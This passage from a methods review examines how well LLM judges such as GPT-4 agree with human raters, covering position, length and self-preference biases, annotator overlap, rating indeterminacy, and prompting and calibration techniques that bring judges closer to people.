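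The allowance strongly affects the results. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, every model failed on all but one dataset at values below 0.05, and nearly all passed on almost every dataset at values above 0.3. A report that a judge "passed" is not very informative unless it also gives the allowance.

A judge can also do well because it uses the labels in the same proportions as people. On summaries, the small model Mistral-v3 had the highest average rate of matching or beating a person, yet its correlation with human scores was only 0.12. Annotators had given 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral-v3 was the only model whose scores were similarly skewed. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each quality separately and describe a way to give rare labels more weight.

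### When more than one rating is defensible

A reader comparing two travel posts may find one more vivid and the other more accurate, and think that either could reasonably win. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from disagreement between people because a single person can find several ratings correct.

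Most studies make raters choose one option, which can make identical views look different. Suppose 60% of people think a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic, and 40% think it is clearly not toxic. If the first group chooses "not toxic" when forced to pick, the pooled label will be "not toxic". A judge with the same mix of views that picks "toxic" whenever either label is fair will answer "toxic" 60% of the time, and the researcher will count those answers as errors.

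Guerdan and colleagues instead recommend asking people and judges to select every rating they consider reasonable. They compared this approach with the usual single-label method on 11 rating tasks with eight models. For the toxicity of online comments, the single-label method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When raters could select all reasonable labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse.

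Collecting more votes of the usual kind does not solve the problem. *Beyond correlation* proposes comparing the full distribution of ratings instead of the majority rating, but Guerdan and colleagues found this unreliable too, because raters still had to pick one option. They prove that, under their model of how people rate, a researcher can recover the full set of acceptable ratings only if the task has an option for every combination of ratings. A yes-or-no question would need a "maybe", with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

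In a comparison of two chatbots, a tie button could let judges record that either answer could win, but only if the instructions told them to use it that way. The MT-Bench experts were asked to use it sparingly, so some may have voted for one answer even though they thought the other could also have won.

### How many labels people need to share

A researcher can measure human agreement only on items that at least two people have labelled. To save money, many projects give most items to one person. If two people both label 5% of 1,000 items and agree on 70% of those 50, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. If they both label 25%, it falls to about six.

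SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a September 2026 paper of that name, reports that at 5% overlap between pairs of annotators, a validation study could make the wrong decision about using a judge 25% of the time and pick the wrong judge as the best of ten 65% of the time. It recommends an overlap of about 25%, unless the judge is a borderline case. It also says that spreading the shared items across informative groups, instead of choosing them at random, can halve the number of good judges that a study wrongly rejects. It does not explain how the paper arrived at these figures, so they are only a rough guide.

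Omar and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind the Alternative Annotator Test, designed a new version for projects in which different people label different items. Each item still needs at least three human labels. A computer repeatedly draws a sample of items with three labels each, replaces one human label per item with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the researchers can be statistically confident that

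*α* with the judge > *α* among people − 0.1 × (1 − *α* among people)

On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, alpha among people was 0.28, so a judge could lower it to about 0.21 and still pass. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 35% of cases with one standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

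The allowance grows as people disagree more, so when they hardly agree at all, even a judge that answers at random can pass. In simulations, this sometimes happened when alpha among people was below 0.1, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref meets that condition, but most of their other datasets of preferences between AI outputs, which cover images, video and speech, do not.

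## Where and why does GPT-4 depart from people?

The GPT-4 of 2023 differed from people partly at random and partly in predictable ways. It tended to favour the first of two similar answers, and it often accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions. It wrongly preferred padded answers far less often than other judges of the time did. The evidence that it favoured its own answers is weaker.

### Errors that average out and errors that remain

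Random errors largely cancel out over many questions. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared the same answers ten times at the setting that minimises randomness. Some verdicts changed between runs, but the same chatbot won overall every time. One chatbot was clearly stronger, so the overall result might have been less stable in a closer contest.

GPT-4's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions, Vicuna won 51.3% of comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 2.5% and 82.5%. Because this error is systematic, repeating the experiment with the answers in the same order might not reveal it.

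Putting the answers in random order spreads the error from answer position evenly over both chatbots, so it favours neither, although it still pulls their win rates towards 50%. Random order does not help if a judge favours long answers or its own answers, because those preferences apply wherever the answer appears. They can therefore change a ranking even in a large study. GPT-4's generous scoring is also systematic, but it does not change the ranking if every chatbot benefits equally.

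### The order of the answers

To measure position bias, researchers show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and check whether it picks the same one. Zheng and colleagues made this test deliberately hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave 80 pairs of very similar answers.

| Judge (2023) | Consistent in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
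|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 24 pairs and the second in only four, which suggests bias rather than guessing. A judge that guessed would also change its verdict often, but it would favour each position about equally. Part of Claude's bias came from the assistants' names. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%, while GPT-4's hardly changed.

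Wang and colleagues found that the effect of answer order depended strongly on which chatbots GPT-4 compared. Reversing the order changed its verdict in 37 of 80 comparisons between Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, but in only four of 80 between Vicuna-13B and the weaker Alpaca-13B.

A simple model explains the difference. Let *d* be how much better the judge considers answer A than answer B, and let *b* be a bonus that it gives to whichever answer comes first. Then

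A wins in first place if *d* + *b* > 0

A wins in second place if *d* − *b* > 0

Swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict only when the gap between their values is smaller than the bonus. With a bonus of one point, a judge that values two answers at 8 and 7.5 will change its verdict after a swap, but a judge that values them at 8 and 5 will not. Similarly, GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on order when its scores for the two answers were within a point of each other, and were fairly stable when the scores were at least three points apart.

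Consistency also varied by type of question. Zheng and colleagues found consistent verdicts for 86% of mathematics and coding questions, 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. A consistent verdict may still be wrong, and they note that judges often gave confident but mistaken verdicts on mathematics and coding.

Even the direction of the bias can change. GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in Zheng and colleagues' test, but the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT favoured the second in Wang and colleagues'. GPT-4o-mini shows a similar reversal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. On news summaries, however, *BayesJudge* found that the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 273 pairs, and whichever came first for only 27. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a correction measured on one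 task will suit another.

Norman and colleagues measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdicts of recent judges. The table compares that rate with Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's repeated runs.

| Judge | Alpha between repeated runs, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
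| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 35% on near-identical answers, because many MT-Bench pairs come from chatbots of very different quality. Zheng and colleagues' tests on pairs of different chatbots, where GPT-4 was inconsistent in 1% to 33% of cases, are a closer comparison. The best recent judges seem much less sensitive to order, but GPT-5.4 changed its verdict more often than the older GPT-4.1 on MT-Bench.

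Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of any judge in this test, but its verdicts on MT-Bench also depended the most on the order of the answers. A judge can be both repeatable and order-dependent if, for example, it always chooses the first answer.

Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, defined as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. It is 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.045 for GPT-4o, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's score looks too high for that definition. If the same answer wins after the two answers swap positions, each position has won once, so only verdicts that change can favour a position. Qwen changed 18.9% of its verdicts, so without ties its score could not exceed about 0.095. Ties or a factor of two in the calculation might explain the excess, so the scores are more useful for ranking judges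 than for estimating the size of the bias.

### Longer answers

Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new version before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-4 failed in two of the 23 cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude each failed in 21 (91.3%). Repetition is a crude form of padding, so the test does not show how GPT-4 judges answers with subtler padding.

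Many studies instead measure how often a judge chooses the longer answer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the comparisons where they named a winner, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of this preference may not be bias, because the extra words may have carried useful information.

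People often prefer longer answers too, as the 62% score of *AlpacaEval*'s longer-answer rule showed. If people choose the longer answer in 62% of comparisons, a judge that chooses it in 75% has a length bias of 13 points relative to theirs.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared scores from nine judges, including GPT-4o, with human scores for the same answers. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for the human scores. This suggests that the judges mostly rewarded length when people did.

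Soumik separated useful length from filler with two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer was more complete, and all five judges preferred it at least 88% of the time. In the other, the longer answer contained filler. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 marked the filler down, but the other judges tended to favour longer answers regardless of content.

Norman and colleagues report almost no correlation between answer length and verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). They suggest that length bias has become a much smaller problem, at least with their prompt. That is surprising because if people prefer longer answers and the judges usually agree with people, the judges' verdicts should show some link with length. The calculation may have hidden this link. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a real preference for length would cancel out if the researchers did not match each verdict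 to the longer answer. Soumik did match them and found that most judges favoured longer answers.

### Wrong answers that look right

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4's grading on ten math questions, showing it answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgements, GPT-4 graded an incorrect answer as correct. The number fell to six when they prompted GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading, and to three when they included a reference solution from a separate call in the prompt.

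One example suggests that the separate call helped by preventing the chatbots' mistakes from influencing GPT-4's own solution. Two chatbots were asked how many whole numbers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. One gave the correct answer, 19, without any working. The other correctly narrowed the range to −15 < *x* < 5 but miscounted the whole numbers in it as 20. GPT-4 was supposed to solve the problem independently, but it repeated the second chatbot's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and judged 20 correct. When GPT-4 was given the question alone, it answered 19.

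GPT-4 also sometimes confused one chatbot's answers with the other's. In another example, a user asked for five ideas for turning artworks into activities for children, then for a detailed plan of the second idea. One chatbot correctly planned the second idea on its own list, which was about a Dalí painting. GPT-4 checked this plan against the other chatbot's list, where the second idea was about the *Mona Lisa*, and marked it as irrelevant. The researchers had split the conversation across two prompts, and such mistakes became much rarer when they showed GPT-4 both conversations in full.

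Ordinary human votes are a poor test for these errors because voters may miss them too. Benchmarks such as LLMBar and JudgeBench therefore use pairs in which one answer is better by an objective standard. In LLMBar (2023), only one answer follows the instruction, though the other may look more polished. JudgeBench's questions come from areas such as mathematics and coding.

On JudgeBench, where guessing would score about 50%, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the correct answer 66.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached 75.1%, GPT-5.4 81.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%. The limits on built-in reasoning applied here too.

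Judges that struggled to identify the correct answer also tended to be more sensitive to order. GPT-4o-mini was right 67.6% of the time, and swapping the answers changed 38.0% of its verdicts, three times the rate on MT-Bench. This fits the model in which the first answer gets a bonus. A judge that cannot tell a correct solution from a wrong one perceives little difference between them, so position can decide the verdict even though the real difference is large.

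Models that are better at answering questions also tend to be better at judging answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 11 models solved problems with how well they judged solutions. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for coding.

### A judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude gave its own one about 25 points higher. But both judges also favoured some other chatbots more than people did, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether self-preference existed. A controlled test would have required rewriting one model's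 answer in another's style without changing its quality.

Bias towards a model's own answers is hard to measure, because a good model should often prefer them. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%. A panel of three other models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so comparing only Qwen's and Llama's judgements could wrongly suggest that Qwen was biased towards its own answers.

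By this measure, small models had by far the most self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself a win rate 41.7 percentage points higher than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. But a weak model can produce such a gap by guessing, without favouring itself. If its answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons and it guesses, it will choose its own answers about 50% of the time, an excess of 42 points.

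Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by taking comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse, replacing that answer with a similarly bad one from another model, and checking whether the judge's preference changed. With this control, Qwen2.5-0.5B's apparent self-preference disappeared on the *Beyond the Surface* data. Across all their experiments, 89.6% of the measured self-preference remained when the bad answer came from another model, so that share reflected poor judgement rather than favouritism.

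GPT-4 showed no self-preference in this test. On one set of news summaries, when its own summary was the worse of the two, GPT-4 gave it an average 49% probability of being better. For other models' worse summaries, the average was about 67%, inferred from the figures. A second set gave a similar result. The two sets contained only 59 and 104 such comparisons, and GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were worse.

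Some larger models did favour themselves. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that when Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics question wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, Qwen favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 19 points on factual questions and by 20 points in mathematics, though the mathematics result came from only 20 questions.

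Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to control for quality. Three people rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and the same models acted as judges. In simplified form, the analysis was

judge's score = *a* + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the judge wrote the answer) + *λ* (if a related model wrote it)

*γ* measures self-preference, and *λ* measures a preference for the judge's model family, such as other GPT models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of related models. The effect was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but similar to the difference between the two models' average scores. Most judges showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries, which may help explain why GPT-4 showed none on summaries. However, the human ratings were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. If the ratings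 missed real differences in quality, those differences could look like self-preference in the analysis.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied family preference in four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. The same answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support from a related judge than from the other judges, and 6.7 points more on average. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers.

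Familiarity may be part of the cause. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text, and text from related models was about twice as predictable to the judges, piece by piece, as text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%, but that does not prove predictability caused it.

Hiding who wrote each answer may only partly remedy a judge's preference for its own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer and found no self-preference when judges did not know who had made each choice. Judges scored a choice higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, even if the label was false. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did,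 and revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect.

A preference of this size could change a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues found that their average of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of *AlpacaEval* 2.0, a later version of the benchmark. Half of those gaps were about one point or less.

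## Does changing how GPT-4 is asked bring it closer to people?

Changing the procedure can bring GPT-4's judgements closer to people's, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. In an experiment with only 80 questions, Wang and colleagues raised its agreement with the human majority from 52.7% to 62.5% without using human labels. Several later methods helped weak judges much more than strong ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent but did not make it agree with people more often.

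### Reasons first, then several scores in both orders

Wang and colleagues started from the Vicuna project's prompt, which told GPT-4 to give two scores and then explain them. A language model writes its text in order, so an explanation that comes after the scores cannot affect them. The researchers changed the procedure in four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes its explanation first and then scores both answers from 1 to 10.
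2. The researchers repeat this *k* times, with enough randomness for the explanations and scores to differ. They used *k* = 3.
3. They swap the answers and collect another *k* evaluations. The answer with the higher average over all 2*k* evaluations wins.
4. They measure how much the 2*k* verdicts conflict and pass the least stable pairs to human annotators.

If *Sᵢ* is an answer's score in the *i*-th evaluation when it comes first, and *S′ᵢ* is its score when it comes second, its final score is

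score = Σ(*Sᵢ* + *S′ᵢ*) / 2*k*

For the last step, each evaluation counts as a win, a tie or a loss for one of the chatbots. If *pᵥ* is the share of evaluations with verdict *v*, the instability of the pair is the entropy of its verdicts:

entropy = −Σ *pᵥ* ln *pᵥ*

The entropy is 0 if all the verdicts agree and 1.10 if they split evenly between the three options. Suppose GPT-4 gives these scores:

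| Evaluation | First answer | Vicuna's score | ChatGPT's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vicuna | 8 | 7 | Vicuna |
| 2 | Vicuna | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 3 | Vicuna | 9 | 8 | Vicuna |
| 4 | ChatGPT | 7 | 8 | ChatGPT |
| 5 | ChatGPT | 7 | 9 | ChatGPT |
| 6 | ChatGPT | 8 | 8 | Tie |

ChatGPT wins with an average score of 8.00 to Vicuna's 7.83. But the verdicts split evenly, which gives the highest possible entropy. This pair would therefore be among the first sent to a person.

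The entropy score works better when the judge sees the answers in both orders. A judge that always preferred the first answer would give six identical verdicts if it saw only one order, for an entropy of 0. With three evaluations in each order, its verdicts would split three to three, for an entropy of 0.69. When Wang and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT as the judge, choosing pairs by entropy raised agreement more than choosing them at random, and entropy from both orders worked better than entropy from one.

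### What each step added

The reference label for each comparison of Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT was the majority verdict of the three authors who served as annotators. The table shows how often each judge matched that label, with ties counted. For procedures that presented the answers in only one order, the researchers randomised which answer came first and averaged the results of 100 runs.

| Procedure | GPT-4 agreement | GPT-4 kappa | ChatGPT agreement | ChatGPT kappa |
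|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 52.7% | 0.24 | 44.4% | 0.06 |
| Reasons first | 56.5% | 0.29 | 52.6% | 0.23 |
| Reasons first, three samples | 58.7% | 0.30 | 53.2% | 0.24 |
| Reasons first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | 0.33 | 55.6% | 0.27 |
| Reasons first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | 58.8% | 0.31 |
| The same, with people judging 20% of pairs | 73.8% | 0.56 | 71.3% | 0.52 |

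The individual annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.54.

Wang and colleagues designed the method to correct position bias, but showing the answers in both orders accounts for little of GPT-4's improvement. Having GPT-4 give its reasons first added 3.8 points, and taking six samples instead of one added another 4.4. Splitting those six samples between the two orders added only 1.6 points, which is little more than one question. The split added 3.2 points for ChatGPT, whose verdicts depended more on the order of the answers.

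The improvement also varied by type of question. GPT-4's agreement with human judgements rose from 41% to 80% on the ten writing questions, which accounts for about half of the overall gain, but fell slightly on role-play and numerical estimation. These category figures imply an overall agreement of 65% for the full automatic method, not the reported 62.5%, so they may come from a separate run.

The automatic steps raised the cost of judging all 80 pairs with GPT-4 from $2.00 to $6.38, which is still far less than the cost of one annotator.

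### How much of the improvement is real?

With 80 pairs, an agreement rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's 62.5% therefore runs from about 52% to 73%.

Because the two procedures judged the same pairs, the uncertainty in the gain depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. A gain of eight pairs would be convincing if the new procedure corrected nine verdicts and made one wrong, but chance could easily explain it if the procedure corrected 24 and made 16 wrong. Wang and colleagues do not report these counts. Each automatic step raised agreement for both judges, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real, although both results rely on the same questions and labels.

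A sample this small is even less useful for comparing refined methods with one another. *ChatEval* (2023) used the same human labels to test a debate between several copies of a judge. Compared with a single judge, debate raised agreement by 6.2 points for ChatGPT and by 2.5 points, or two questions, for GPT-4.

The human figure of 71.7% also needs correcting, because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the majority. On average, the final label matched 2.15 of the three annotators' votes, which implies that two annotators agreed with each other between 43% and 58% of the time. The rate would be 43% if every pair of answers had at least a two-to-one majority, and 58% if every disagreement were a three-way split.

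By a similar calculation, GPT-4 would have agreed with a single annotator about 45% of the time before the automatic steps and about 50% after them. This assumes that GPT-4 was equally accurate on disputed and undisputed pairs and that its errors were split evenly between the other two verdicts. So GPT-4 may already have agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with one another, even though its 62.5% looks much worse than their 71.7%.

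The final jump to 73.8% is mostly a result of the study's design. For the 20% of pairs that went to people, Wang and colleagues used the annotators' majority opinion, which is also the reference label, so those 16 pairs were certain to count as correct. The cost of the ChatGPT version supports this reading, since $18.30 is the price of the automatic steps plus three annotators' work on a fifth of the pairs.

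Choosing the 16 pairs at random would have raised agreement to about 70%:

62.5% + 20% × 37.5% = 70%

The entropy rule added the remaining four points or so. GPT-4 had been wrong on nine of the 16 pairs the rule selected. A random selection would be expected to include six such errors, and would include nine or more about 8% of the time. Together with the ChatGPT test, this is reasonable evidence that the rule finds difficult pairs, but it does not show that GPT-4 with some human help is a better judge than a person. The rule also does not guarantee that the verdicts it leaves to GPT-4 are correct.

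### Why GPT-4 started at only 52.7%

The 85% agreement from MT-Bench excludes ties, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-4's much lower starting figure. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched the majority of the MT-Bench experts on 67% of first-turn comparisons.

The remaining gap has at least two likely causes. MT-Bench included many pairs of chatbots of unequal quality, whereas Wang and colleagues compared two that were so close that GPT-4 changed its verdict in 46% of cases when they swapped the order of the answers. Their annotators also seem to have found the choice difficult, since they agreed with one another less often than the MT-Bench experts, who agreed on 63% of first-turn comparisons.

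The prompt also differed. Zheng and colleagues already had GPT-4 explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and judge every pair in both orders. When they asked it for two scores instead of a preference, its consistency on near-identical answers fell from 65.0% to 51.2%. With their standard prompt, GPT-4 was consistent on 73.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B. With Wang and colleagues' starting prompt, it was consistent on about 54% of comparisons between nearly the same pair of models, though on different questions.

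The MT-Bench figure therefore already reflects two of Wang and colleagues' improvements, so a researcher who uses a similar procedure is unlikely to gain another ten points by adopting their method.

The two procedures treat unstable verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues called a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Wang and colleagues averaged six scores for each answer. Two such averages are seldom equal, so their method will usually produce a winner even for pairs that people consider equally good. Which approach agrees better with people depends partly on how often the annotators choose a tie.

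### A larger test of averaging

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested several changes on a much larger scale in 2026, using GPT-5.4 and Claude models with their built-in reasoning switched off or unused. It used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10 and had to give the correct answer the highest score. A tie counted as an error.

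| Procedure | GPT-5.4 accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, with a one-line criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of eight, with a scored reference example | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Average of eight, with a one-line criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |

Averaging eight scores brought the largest gain, and averaging three achieved about 70% of that gain. Averaging helped partly by breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% of questions with one score per answer to 4.5% with eight. If no other verdicts changed, averaging resolved about 62% of the broken ties correctly. The gain would look much smaller under a rule that gave partial credit for ties.

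Even when the researchers set the randomness to zero, the models' scores varied between runs, so averaging eight scores still raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

The one-line criterion specified what the judge should look for in each type of question, such as valid steps and a correct final answer in mathematics. It cost almost nothing and raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2% with a single score. The researchers fixed the wording before collecting any results, so they did not choose it to fit the test. But they used the benchmark's categories to match each question to a criterion. In ordinary chat, a person or program would first have to classify the request.

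The most useful scored reference example was a bad answer from the same category of question, which raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% when the judge gave a single score. When the judge gave eight scores, the example made almost no difference. An example from a different category worked as well as a good answer from the same category, which suggests that the examples helped the judge use the scale more consistently without giving it much information about the task. The example's score came from GPT-5.4, not from a person, so it could not show the judge how people use the scale.

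The cheapest way to reach high accuracy was to average a smaller model's scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, with eight averaged scores and the criterion, reached 85.8% at 1.3 times the cost of a single score from GPT-5.4. Smaller models gained more from averaging. Accuracy rose by 19.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano, 14.4 for GPT-5.4 mini and 9.8 for the full model.

These results are much more precise than those from 80 Vicuna questions, but they measure something different, because RewardBench 2 tests whether a judge can find the designated best answer. For questions of taste, averaging makes the judge's own preference clearer, which people may not share.

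### Teaching the judge with examples and criteria

Another option is to include complete examples of good judging in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples, with judgements that GPT-4 itself had written. The first answer was better in one example, the second was better in another, and the two tied in the last. The researchers then repeated their test on pairs of near-identical answers from GPT-3.5.

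| | Without examples | With three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent in both orders | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Favoured the first answer | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Favoured the second answer | 5.0% | 12.5% |

The examples almost removed GPT-4's preference for the first answer. But Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes on MT-Bench about as often with the examples as without them. The longer prompts also made each call four times as expensive, so they left the examples out of their main experiments.

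These results are compatible because a judge can become more consistent by calling more ties between nearly identical answers, but this will not help it choose between answers that differ in ways people care about. Examples can also introduce a new bias. They moved GPT-3.5's preference from the first answer to the second, even though its consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0%.

Human labels can give the judge information missing from its own examples. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) introduced AutoCalibrate, which uses expert scores to find better grading criteria. The researcher shows a language model some texts with their expert scores and asks it to infer sets of criteria that explain the scores. The judge then scores labelled texts under each set, and the researcher keeps the sets whose scores correlate best with the experts'. Finally, the model revises these criteria using texts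 that the judge mis-scored.

In symbols, the judge's score for text *d* on quality *a* is

*ŝ* = LLM(*T*(*d*, *C*, *a*))

where *T* is the prompt template and *C* the criteria. AutoCalibrate leaves the model and the template alone and searches for the *C* that gives the highest correlation with the expert scores.

This approach can correct for things that Wang and colleagues' automatic steps cannot. If experts care more about accuracy than style, their labels can reveal it, whereas repeated sampling and swapping cannot. But a search over many criteria can also find wording that fits the labelled texts by luck, so a fair test must use human scores that were not used in the search.

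### Making the judge's preferences more balanced

Two methods try to improve a judge without human labels by exploiting a simple fact: if the answers appear in random order, the first one should win about half the time. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, applied this to the wording of the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase an instruction, ran the judge with each version, kept the most balanced one and repeated the process for five rounds. With two options, their measure of balance is

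fairness = −|0.5 − *p*|

where *p* is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses option A. For one instruction about the coherence of summaries, fairness improved from −0.288 to −0.007. The judge had been choosing one option in about 79% of comparisons, and the best paraphrase brought this down to about 51%.

The more balanced instructions also tended to produce judgements that agreed better with people's. On Topical-Chat, the Spearman correlation with human ratings of overall quality rose from 0.14 to 0.46 for Llama-3 8B and from 0.22 to 0.28 for Mistral 7B. Balance alone does not make a judge accurate, since a coin toss is also balanced, so the method relies on the judge already having some ability to recognise quality that its bias partly hides.

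Averaging over both orders helped more than searching for a prompt. On news summaries, Llama-3 8B's average correlation with human ratings was 0.48 with the original instructions, 0.56 with the prompt search, 0.61 with both orders averaged, and 0.64 with the two methods combined. Zhou and colleagues tested only these two small judges, so GPT-4 might gain less.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, leave the prompt unchanged and adjust the judge's probabilities instead. Let *s*₀ be the probability that the judge chooses label A when A marks the first of two answers, which we can call X. The researchers then move X to second place but keep its label, which gives *s*₁. They also give label A to the other answer, Y, which gives *s*₂. A function *g* converts all these probabilities, and the method looks for the *g* that minimises

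Σ {[*g*(*s*₀) + *g*(*s*₂) − 1]² + [*g*(*s*₀) − *g*(*s*₁)]² − *λ*[*g*(*s*₀) − *g*(*s*₂)]²}

The first term is smallest when the probabilities that X and Y win add up to 1. The second is smallest when moving X makes no difference. Without the third term, *g* could satisfy both conditions by turning every probability into 0.5, which would make the judge useless. Li and colleagues also require *g* to preserve order, so a higher original probability cannot become a lower converted one.

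Suppose a judge chooses the answer labelled A with probability 0.8 when that answer is X and 0.6 when it is Y, so it favours whichever answer is labelled A. If *g* lowers these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the judge prefers X both times. This doesn't require a person to say that X is better, because the stronger of the judge's two original preferences decides the result.

The benefit was large for Llama-3-8B, a weak judge, and negligible for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, to measure how consistent each judge's verdicts were across different arrangements of MT-Bench answers. Kappa rose from 0.144 to 0.286 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.373 to 0.397 for ChatGPT, but only from 0.724 to 0.726 for GPT-4o. Agreement with human verdicts, excluding ties, rose from 67.1% to 70.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 72.7% to 73.0% for ChatGPT.

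Telling a judge to be fair was less reliable. An instruction to ignore order, length and labels raised GPT-4o's kappa on MT-Bench to 0.742 but lowered its average over three benchmarks from 0.781 to 0.776. The Vicuna prompt also told GPT-4 not to let order affect its judgement, yet GPT-4 changed nearly half of its verdicts in the close contest when the answers were swapped.

### Ranking answers instead of scoring them

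Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, argue that direct scores match human ones poorly mainly because models and people have different standards for each score. When they adjusted a judge's scores to match the overall distribution of human scores, the average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on summaries. Their alternative, PairS, ranks texts by having the judge compare two at a time and choose the better one.

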